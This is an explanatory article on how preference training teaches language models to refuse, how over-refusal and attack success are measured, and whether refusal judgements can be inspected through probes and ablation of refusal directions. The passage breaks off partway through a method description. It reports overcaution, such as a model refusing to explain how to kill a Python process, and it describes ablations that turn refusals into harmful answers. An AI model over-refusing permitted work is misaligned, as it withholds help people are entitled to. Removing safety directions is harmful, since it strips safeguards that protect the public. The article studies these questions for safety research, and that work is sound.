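# How far safety behaviour learned from preferences can be inspected in language models

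## How a language model is taught to refuse

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Developers who release such models as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for a weapon or the text of a scam email. They do this largely by showing the model examples of the answers they want and, for many requests, marking which of two answers is better. This training does not require the model to state whether it treated a request as acceptable, so people who want to check that judgement have to look for it in the model's internal numbers or in text the model writes before it answers.

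*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reproduces the reply of a safety-trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to the question "How can I kill a Python process?" The question is about how to stop a running program written in the programming language Python, which is a routine task for programmers. The model replied, "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide assistance with illegal or harmful activities," then discussed ethics and the well-being of others without mentioning Python. It may have misjudged the request as one about violence, or the word "kill" may have triggered a stock apology regardless of what followed it. The reply fits both explanations, so it isn't enough to determine which is right.

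In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), the untuned version of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was asked the same question eight times and never refused. Its first answer recommended Python's `os.kill` function. The comparison is loose because the two models are different, but it suggests that this kind of refusal comes from the later stages of training.

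### What there is to look at inside a model

Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every request. Olmo 3 7B has about seven billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its parameters while it processes one request. Parameters are like a shop's price list, and activations are like the subtotals for one customer's basket.

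The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer adds to every list. The list at a token's position, as the layers update it, is called the residual stream. In the Python question, the list at "process" at first reflects only that word. The layers gradually add information from the words before it, until the list can reflect the sense of stopping a program.

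A list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. To find a direction for French, a researcher can average the activations for many French sentences, do the same for English ones, and subtract the English average from the French one. The researcher can then roughly score how French a new sentence is by measuring how far its activations lie along the arrow.

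A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a trained model's activations. They might train it on the activations for a thousand product reviews, each labelled "favourable" or "unfavourable", and then test it on reviews it has not seen. If it does well, the property is decodable, meaning that it can be predicted from the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

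### Pretraining and example refusals

Most developers of large models keep their training data private. Olmo 3 is a useful guide to the training process because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) published the data and intermediate versions along with the final models.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then more briefly on long documents. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter version, these steps took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, and all the training that turned it into an assistant took place in the remaining nine.

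Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no fixed habit of answering questions. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) note in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that the pretraining objective favours statistically probable text over factually correct or safe text.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests paired with answers that the developer wants it to imitate. Some of these answers are refusals, which are trained on like any other example. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators to invent prompts that might draw out unsafe behaviour and then write a safe answer to each. It instructed them to address any immediate safety concern first, then explain the risks, and then add further information if possible.

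Developers mix such examples with answers to harmless requests, since a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a single weight sets how much the refusals count relative to the ordinary answers. A heavier weight on refusals makes the model safer but may make it less useful.

A few hundred safety examples can be enough to train a language model to refuse most harmful requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. Their Llama-3.1-8B then complied with only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, but it also complied with only 39% of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

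Kim and Kim then kept the same 256 requests but deleted the stock apology from the example answers, leaving the explanation of what was wrong with the request. Compliance with the harmless questions rose to 71%. Compliance stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on a second list of harmful requests. The wording of the example answers therefore had a large effect on which requests the model refused.

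### Learning from comparisons

Writing good example answers is slow. Meta's team found that Llama 2's safe answers were often more detailed than those an average annotator wrote, so after a few thousand examples they switched to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with a team of about 40 contractors. After supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, the work ran as follows:

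1. **Labelled pairs.** For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
2. **The reward model.** The team trained a second network, with six billion parameters, to read a prompt and an answer and return a single number. Training pushed the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one.
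3. **Reinforcement learning.** The main model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the main model's parameters so that high-scoring answers became more probable. A penalty kept the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, which limits how far it can drift towards text that the reward model happens to overrate.

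The labels are noisy. Two labellers from the training team agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. During training, labellers also had to put helpfulness to the user first, even when the request was potentially harmful, which is odd given the later use of RLHF for safety. Harmlessness took priority only in the final evaluation.

Meta adapted the method to refusal. Its annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and picked the safest of several answers, and Meta trained a separate safety reward model on those choices. *Llama 2* shows how the model's response to one prompt changed. An early version, asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, wrote one with a story about a robbery abroad. A later version, after safety RLHF, declined and called the request unethical and potentially illegal.

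Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) no longer always requires new human judgements. Some developers have another AI system compare the responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses "RLHF" to mean reinforcement learning against an existing public reward model, with no new human labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and trains a second copy directly on the pairs. Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the frozen copy's probabilities. The model does not have to write new answers during training. Srivastava and Aggarwal report that DPO can match or exceed PPO-based RLHF on tasks such as summarisation, with a much simpler training setup.

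Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the frozen copy as well. It combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, in which the model learns to imitate the preferred answer and is penalised when the rejected answer is too probable by comparison.

Current recipes apply several of these methods in sequence. Olmo 3 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where much of the reward comes from checks such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the recipe uses 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, accounts for 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

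A later training stage can undo some of the safety gained in an earlier one. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from Olmo 3 7B at every stage. On SORRY-Bench, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and fell to 3.0% after SFT for the version without written-out reasoning. DPO then raised the rate, and the finished model ended at 3.9%. On a second test, the same model went from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT and finished at 9.8%.

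*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) also reports cases where models learned to refuse mostly from the SFT demonstrations, then lost some of those refusals during DPO. The preference pairs in these experiments came mainly from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. The loss probably has more to do with the content of the pairs than with any defect in DPO, since pairs chosen mostly for general quality do little to reinforce refusal. Meta's pairs, which were chosen for safety, increased refusals.

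### Two errors and how researchers count them

A model can make two kinds of mistake when deciding whether to refuse a request. Harmful compliance is giving a harmful answer to a harmful request. Over-refusal, which some researchers call false refusal or exaggerated safety, is refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one.

The usual measure of harmful compliance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. A tester takes a list of such requests, often wraps them in a jailbreak (wording designed to get round the safety training), collects the answers, and has a person or another model judge each one. The result depends on each of these choices. Latif and colleagues stress that their own closely related "unsafe rate" varies with the judge, the prompts and the settings used to generate text. For models that write out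 their reasoning, the result also depends on whether the judge reads only the final answer, since harmful detail can appear in the reasoning before a refusal.

A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without a measure of over-refusal. The standard measure is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones in ten different ways, with 25 prompts for each. Some use words that have a second, innocent meaning, as in the question about killing a Python process. Others place violence inside a video game, ask for the definition of an alarming word, or request private details about a fictional character.

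The team made 200 contrasting unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". A model that answers the first and refuses the second must be using more than the word "kill".

Röttger and colleagues sorted answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, the last covering replies that object and then help anyway. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the pattern is still instructive:

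| Model in 2023 | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

A system prompt is an instruction that comes before the user's message. Adding a cautious one to Mistral made it answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. GPT-4 did fairly well on both kinds of request, so reducing one error does not always increase the other by the same amount.

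There is still a trade-off between refusing unsafe prompts and helping with safe ones. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate between 0 and 0.7% for a small Llama model with an added internal safety switch. On XSTest, the same design refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but helped with only about a third of the safe ones, compared with 94.8% for the unmodified model.

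Refusal rates on XSTest are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are refused, because every safe prompt in the set is meant to look suspicious. Meta found that Llama 2 wrongly refused about 0.05% of prompts on a general helpfulness test, but a much higher share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Both rates rose as Meta added safety data. XSTest is also limited to short English questions with no follow-up turns, and Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score does not prove that a model handles safe prompts well in general.

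Scoring replies by hand takes a lot of work, and simpler methods make mistakes. Counting every reply with a typical apologetic opening as a refusal gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on the safe prompts, compared with 8.4% for full and partial refusals together when scored by hand. One reply wrongly counted as a refusal gave helpful information about disposing of a dead hamster, but began by saying sorry for the loss. Better judges can fix such errors. But even a perfect judge of answers would only label the Python reply a full refusal, which doesn't show whether the model misjudged the request or reacted to a single word.

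## What it means for a safety judgement to be inspectable

The reply about the Python process had two possible explanations, and we could try to tell which is right by looking inside the model. Feng and colleagues, who added the internal safety switch to a small Llama model, argue that ordinary safety training methods such as RLHF and DPO encode safety behaviour implicitly in the parameters, "offering no explicit signal to inspect why a model refuses a request". Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) similarly object in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that these methods only train or audit what a model currently does.

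"Implicitly" could mean that no variable in the architecture represents the judgement, that the behaviour isn't confined to one place in the model, or that nobody can read the judgement without first training a tool to do so. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the other two, so each needs its own test.

### Three readings of "implicit"

The designers of standard models such as Llama 2 and Olmo 3 set aside no component for judging safety. They reserved none of the numbers in the residual stream for harm or refusal. Meta's safety reward model output a safety score, but it was not part of Llama 2 itself. The lack of a dedicated component is due to the architecture rather than to RLHF or DPO, since a developer could add a safety variable to a model and then train that model with DPO.

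Feng and colleagues describe safety knowledge as "distributed across billions of parameters with no clear locus of control". To refute that, a researcher would need to find a small part of the model whose removal stops refusals but leaves other abilities intact.

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, ran a partial test of this kind on five models that accept spoken requests. They had a synthetic voice read out 588 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. They computed a direction in the activations that separated the two groups, then removed it at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which has 28 layers, removing the direction at any layer from 14 to 26 weakened the model's lean towards refusal, with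 the largest effect at layer 17. Removing it at layer 8 had little effect.

A direction in a band of layers is far more compact than billions of parameters. But Foo and Lee caution that they found where the lean towards refusal depends on the direction, and the model may compute the refusal elsewhere. The parameters that produce the direction could still be spread across the whole network, even if the behaviour is compact in the activations.

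The claim about trained readers fails if someone can read the judgement using only what the model already provides. Foo and Lee's measure of refusal comes close. They fixed one list of words that typically open a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", and another of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". They then compared the probabilities that the model gives these words as the first word of its answer:

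*G* = log(total probability of the refusal openings) − log(total probability of the compliant openings)

A *G* of zero means the two kinds of opening are equally likely. In Foo and Lee's stored Qwen2.5-Omni answers, all 300 refusals began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". When a model's openings are this regular, anyone who can see the token probabilities can predict a refusal before the first word appears, without a trained reader. *G* does not show whether the model classified the request as harmful.

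The logit lens applies the model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the words the model would favour if it stopped there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, warn that earlier layers may hold information in a form that the final step cannot read properly. So some outcomes can be read without training, but reading the judgement behind them may still require it.

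### Five properties of a readout

Call any value that an inspector takes from a model, and treats as a record of its safety judgement, a readout. A readout may have any of these properties:

- **Decodable:** an outside reader can predict the judgement from it.
- **Explicit:** the designers set the variable aside for the judgement and fixed what its values mean.
- **Causally used:** changing its value changes the model's behaviour in the way that the meaning of the value predicts.
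- **Complete:** no other route inside the model produces or prevents a refusal.
- **Explanatory:** it identifies the feature of the request, or the rule, that decided the matter.

A signal can be explicit and decodable without being causally used. Suppose an electrician connects a lamp in parallel with the brake of a factory press and labels it "BRAKE". An observer can tell from the lamp whether the brake has power. But if someone removes the bulb, the press still stops just as well. If the cable to the brake snaps beyond the point where the lamp branches off, the lamp lights up and the press keeps running.

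A language model can register a prompt as dangerous and still give a harmful answer. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that this happened with 62 of 200 harmful prompts in its tests, all 62 of which registered as dangerous at layer 20 of the model. An inspector reading that layer would have wrongly expected the model to refuse them.

Decodability is also a weak test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing a sentence cannot add information about its properties. Under a mild assumption, the processing doesn't lose any either, so the activations hold exactly as much information about a grammatical property as the sentence does. The same argument should apply to harmfulness. A sufficiently powerful probe could itself compute whether a request is harmful, using the activations as little more than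 a copy of the text.

Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by giving them control tasks, in which the same probe must learn randomly assigned labels. A probe that does well on random labels is memorising. Belinkov (2021) notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that simple linear probes usually do much better on the real labels than on the random ones, while the gap tends to be small for more complex probes. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply to whole sentences. This makes them harder to use for harmfulness, which is usually a property of a whole request.

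Even a well-controlled probe can detect information that the model does not need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments in which models learned a task from data where a grammatical property had the same value in every example, so the property could not help with the task. Probes still recovered it from the activations.

The labels used to train a probe can also mislead an inspector. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for saying that part of a model represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The third condition matters for over-refusal because a probe trained on human labels of "harmful" and "harmless" learns to match those labels, even on requests the model misjudges. On the Python question,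 a very accurate probe would output "harmless", and an inspector could mistake that for the model's judgement. To diagnose a wrong refusal, the inspector needs a readout that is wrong when the model's judgement is wrong.

#### When changing the readout changes the answer

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a map of Toronto to distinguish carrying information from using it. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a walker doesn't use that information to find a street. The walker could also soak up spilled milk with the map, which would use the paper but not what the map shows. Similarly, a researcher who scrambles a model's activations and sees the answer change has not shown that the model was using a safety judgement. The change has to fit the supposed meaning of the activations. Shifting them away from "harmful"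 should make refusal less likely, and an equally large shift in a random direction should not have that effect.

Foo and Lee's results on Qwen2.5-Omni pass this test at layer 16 but not at layer 8. For harmful requests the average *G* was 6.85, which makes a refusal opening about 940 times as probable as a compliant one. Removing the direction at layer 16 made the two about equally probable. Removing the one at layer 8 lowered the ratio by only about a tenth, although a probe could tell harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at both layers. Removing random directions did almost nothing. On this evidence, the layer 8 direction indicates whether a request is harmful but has little effect on whether the model refuses. Foo and Lee advise safety auditors to intervene on the model and not to rely on probes alone.

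The contrast between layers 8 and 16 is less clear than it looks. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together had 85% of the effect of removing layer 16's direction alone. Layer 8 may therefore matter in combination with its neighbours, though layer 15 has a large effect of its own and could account for much of this. In addition, only the harmless prompts came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the directions with naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest, the drop in *G* at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, so much of the original effect may have come from the form of the prompts. The drop was still far larger than the 0.03 at layer 8.

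An effect on the first word does not always carry over to the whole answer. In the four models that Foo and Lee tested on unseen categories of harm, removing the direction lowered *G* by broadly similar amounts, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in a second model, 10% in a third and none in the fourth. An inspector who cares about harmful answers therefore has to test the readout against whole answers.

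#### Switches and second routes

An emergency stop switch on a press is causally used, because flipping it stops the machine every time. But its position doesn't show why the machine was stopped, which could have been for a trapped hand or a lunch break. A single safety bit inside a model has the same limit, so it doesn't resolve Feng and colleagues' original complaint that nobody can inspect *why* a model refuses.

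An internal signal that affects refusal may not account for every refusal. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing a harm direction at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B cut the refusal rate from about 94% to about 60%. The models therefore used the direction, but most refusals survived its removal. Those refusals may have depended on another mechanism, or the removal may have missed part of the signal. The experiment also stopped each answer after 50 tokens, so the rates could differ for full-length replies.

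Barez and colleagues measure necessity as a matter of degree. They divide the model's performance after a component is removed by its performance before, then subtract the result from 1. When performance is measured by refusal rate, the harm direction scores about 0.36. A score of 1 would mean that the model no longer refused anything after the removal. Completeness can also hold in only one direction. When Feng and colleagues' bit was forced to "unsafe", the model refused everything, but when the bit was forced to "safe", the model still refused 39% of XSTest's unsafe prompts.

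Barez and colleagues' tests include one for stability, which is whether a finding survives a new random seed or a rewording of the input. This test applies to every property above. For example, a readout that is causally used for plainly worded requests may stop working for disguised requests, which an inspector most wants to catch.

#### Two models that refuse in the same words

Two models could both answer "How do I kill my neighbour?" with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", one because it detects a danger to a person and the other because it refuses any request containing the word "kill". If each model had a safety bit that was explicit, causally used and complete, both bits would be set to "unsafe". An inspector would learn from them that both models classed the request as unsafe, but not that one of them was matching a keyword.

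Changing the request can reveal the difference, as XSTest's paired prompts do. The keyword model refuses the Python question but explains how to end a neighbour's life, and the other model does the reverse. This test needs no access to the model's internals, but the inspector must already suspect that the word "kill" matters. An explanatory readout would identify the word, and the inspector could check that explanation by making the same substitution. Barez and colleagues suggest a broader check, which is whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

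The difference matters when someone has to fix the model. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, describes two faults that look the same in refusal rates. Either the encoding damages the model's representation of harm, or the representation survives and the model fails to act on it. The first fault calls for more or better safety data, and the second calls for changing how the model uses the representation it already has.

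### Four questions for an inspector

People who ask for an inspectable safety judgement may want to know whether the model will refuse, what it judged, why it judged so, or what in its training taught it that. For many models, how strongly the first word of the answer leans towards refusal can show whether the model will refuse, but it is a poor guide to what the model judged. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three models, including the chat version of Llama-2-7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer begins. At the end of the request, activations for harmless requests that the model went on to refuse mostly resembled those for other harmless requests. Just before the answer, they resembled those for harmful requests that the model refused. The Python reply could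 therefore be a refusal of something the model had registered as harmless, although an average over many prompts can't show whether that happened in a single case.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar gap in a multilingual model. A readout could detect harm from the middle layers, but the activation change that accompanied refusal occurred mostly in the late layers and was nearly at right angles to the harm direction. In such a model, a readout of refusal cannot replace a readout of judged harm.

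A readout from a finished model shows what the model computes now, but it isn't enough to establish which training examples led to that computation. Barez and colleagues treat training-data attribution as a separate family of methods. Some of these methods search the training data for passages that match the model's output word for word, and others estimate how the model would have differed without particular examples. Retraining gives more direct evidence. When Kim and Kim deleted the stock apologies from their safety examples, training on the edited examples led to fewer refusals of harmless requests.

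None of the four questions strictly requires an explicit signal, but with one, the inspector doesn't have to train a reader or guess what the values were meant to represent.

| Question | Property it needs | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model refuse this request? | Decodable; also causally used and complete if the reading has to hold under attack | A reading that predicts refusal only on familiar requests |
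| What did the model judge? | Decodable and causally used, with a readout for judged harm separate from the one for refusal | An accurate probe that the model's behaviour does not depend on |
| Why did it judge so? | Explanatory, with a check that changing the stated reason changes the outcome | A score or a bit, however reliable |
| What in training taught it that? | None of the five is enough; it takes training-data attribution or retraining | Any readout taken only from the finished model |

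## What preference training specifies and what it leaves open

A preference pair marks one of two answers as better without giving the reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, reproduces an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One answer gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The rater may have preferred it for the correct name, the fuller reply or the caution, and the label would be the same in each case.

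Preference labels on responses to harmful requests also don't record the rater's reason. If a rater prefers a polite refusal over instructions for breaking into a car, the reason could be the danger of the request, the tone of the refusal or a mistake in the instructions. The formulas behind RLHF and DPO make it possible to work out what information training uses from such a label.

### From labels to a reward

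Both methods usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the chance that one item beats the other. Let *x* be the prompt, *y*⁺ the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward, a single number for how good answer *y* is as a reply to *x*. The model assumes that

P(a rater prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

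where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust its parameters to minimise

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

averaged over all the pairs. The loss is high when the rejected answer has the higher score.

The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Suppose a reward model scores a refusal of "How do I kill my neighbour?" at 2 and a compliant answer at −1. Adding 50 to both scores leaves the gap at 3, so the loss stays the same. The added number can differ from prompt to prompt. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that *r*(*x*, *y*) and *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*(*x*) give identical preference probabilities for any function *c* of the prompt alone. The reward's zero level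 is therefore arbitrary for each prompt.

A reward model's score is therefore not an absolute rating of how dangerous a request is. A refusal might score 52 on the neighbour question and 2 on the car question, and the labels would fit just as well with the numbers swapped. A reward model may still score answers to dangerous prompts lower, since networks tend to treat similar prompts similarly, but the loss does not require it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports that some developers shift the scores so that they average zero for every prompt, which sets the zero level by convention rather than from the labels.

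The arbitrary constant does not affect the reward gap between refusing and complying. In the Bradley–Terry model, this gap measures how reliably raters prefer one particular answer to another, not how dangerous the request is. If nearly every rater would prefer a refusal both for a request for a scam email and for a request for a nerve agent, both gaps are large, though the nerve agent request is far more dangerous. The gap also depends on how well the two answers are written. If raters always choose the refusal, no finite gap fits the labels perfectly, so its size partly reflects how long training ran.

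### From a reward to a trained model

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the developer looks for a model that earns a high reward without moving far from its starting point. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and let π₀(*y* | *x*) be the same probability under the frozen starting model, often called the reference. The aim is to maximise

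average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × average of log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)]

where both averages run over prompts and the trained model's own answers. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference. The number β sets the price of moving.

For a single prompt, the problem has an exact solution:

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

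The solution multiplies each answer's starting probability, π₀(*y* | *x*), by exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β), which grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by *Z*(*x*), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.4 multiplies an answer's odds against another by e⁴, or about 55. A large β keeps the model near the reference, while a β close to zero puts almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. A language model can produce too many answers for developers to compute *Z*(*x*), so they approximate the solution with algorithms such as PPO.

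Adding a constant *c*(*x*) to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator of this formula and *Z*(*x*) by the same factor, which then cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only in this way lead to the same optimal model. So even someone who knew the finished model's answer probabilities exactly could not work out the overall level of reward for a prompt.

### How DPO does without the reward model

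Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log[π\*(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model in training in place of the ideal one, gives the DPO loss:

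loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log[π(*y*⁻ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)])

The number inside σ is the margin. A developer can compute it from the probabilities that the two models give the two answers, without a reward model or *Z*(*x*).

The expression β log[π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)] is the implicit reward. Unlike a reward model's score, it has a definite zero, which an answer receives if it is exactly as likely as it was under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues show that this expression picks out one reward from each family of equivalent ones, the one for which the model's probabilities sum to one. The zero therefore depends on a rule about probabilities, not on any label of danger. If training makes some answers to a prompt more likely, it must make others less likely, so the possible answers to a request for a bread recipe will have a mixture of positive and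 negative values, and so will those to a request for a bomb recipe.

### Two models with the same loss

An invented example shows how much the DPO loss leaves open. In it, β is 0.1, the prompt is a harmful request, the preferred answer is a particular refusal, and the rejected answer is a particular set of instructions. The table gives each answer's log probability before training and in two possible trained models.

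| | Before training | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, log-probability | −12 | −8 | −12 |
| Compliant answer, log-probability | −10 | −20 | −24 |
| Refusal, implicit reward | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Compliant answer, implicit reward | 0 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In model A, the refusal has become about 55 times as likely. In model B, it is no more likely than before, and the margin comes entirely from the compliant answer becoming less likely. The loss is the same because both implicit rewards are 0.4 higher in A than in B, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The loss would also be the same if the refusal's log-probability had fallen to −15 and the compliant answer's to −27, even though the refusal would then be one-twentieth as likely as at the start.

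Training need not lead to something like model A. Each DPO update pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, but both answers depend on the same parameters, so a change that lowers the rejected answer can also hold back the preferred one. The strength of the push also depends only on the margin. By Zhao's formula, it is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.2 in both models.

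The two answers are also a tiny part of what the model could write, with about 0.005% of the total probability between them before training. When the compliant answer becomes less probable in model B, the lost probability has to go to other answers, and this pair doesn't specify which. It could go to a reworded refusal or to a reworded version of the same instructions. Other pairs and earlier fine-tuning narrow the possibilities, but a low loss on a harmful prompt isn't enough to show that the model refuses it. Developers have to check that by generating whole answers.

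The loss also doesn't determine which part of the refusal became more likely. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the refusal's rise of 4 in model A could be spread over a whole explanation of the harm or come entirely from the words "I'm sorry".

### Different computations behind the same answers

The DPO loss depends on the parameters only through the probabilities of the answers, so two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. If every harmful prompt in the training pairs contains "kill" and no harmless prompt does, the model that refuses any request containing "kill" could fit the data as well as the model that detects a danger to a person. The keyword model would fit less well if the data also included a pair that prefers a helpful answer to the Python question over a refusal. Each such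 pair rules out some computations, but a finite dataset always leaves others that agree on every pair and differ elsewhere.

RLHF has the same limit, since its reward depends on the text of the answer. Researchers can learn more by measuring how training changed the weights, but the loss doesn't determine those changes either.

There is some evidence that how developers produce training data affects how easy the resulting model is to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) studied models deliberately trained to have particular traits, which let researchers test whether their tools can detect a trait known to be there. For one trait, the researchers regenerated the training data by a different procedure and repeated three kinds of training. The new models were consistently harder to interpret with the logit lens and with steering (adding a direction to the activations and observing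 the output), though the size of the difference varied widely. The comparison doesn't establish that the models gave identical answers, so it only indirectly supports the point about hidden differences.

### What an inspector can recover

An inspector who wants to know what preference training rewarded can look for the reward model, the written labelling instructions, or the labelled pairs.

Developers normally leave the reward model out of the deployed system, but if they kept it, they can use it to score any answer, though the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, as described above. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) add in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that a reward model can accurately predict which answer a judge will prefer without showing why. Reward models are also less reliable on answers unlike those in their training pairs. In Zhao's example, raters prefer detailed answers because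 the short ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model may learn to favour length instead, and the language model trained with it may then write long answers that are less useful. Zhao lists superficial refusals as another possible result of such an error.

DPO has no separate reward model that could be lost, and anyone who has both the trained model and the reference model can compute the implicit reward. Outsiders can do this for Olmo 3 because its intermediate versions are public, but they usually can't for commercial models.

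Written instructions show more directly what the developer asked for. In Constitutional AI, as Srivastava and Aggarwal describe it, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles chosen in advance. OpenAI's instructions to put helpfulness first when labelling training data are a good reason not to treat those labels as judgements of harm. But instructions don't show how a rater or an AI system applied them to a particular pair of answers, and they show even less about what the trained model computes.

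If no instructions survive, researchers can try to reconstruct them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) generates written principles from existing preference data and uses AI annotators to evaluate them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that this is difficult because each data point records a choice but not the reason for it. Different principles can therefore account for the same choices.

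#### Describing what a dataset rewards

Movva and colleagues developed a method that looks for patterns in preference data without a list of hypotheses to start from. It has three steps:

1. **Find the differences.** An existing model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The team subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small network that describes each difference with a few features from a list, here about four out of 32.
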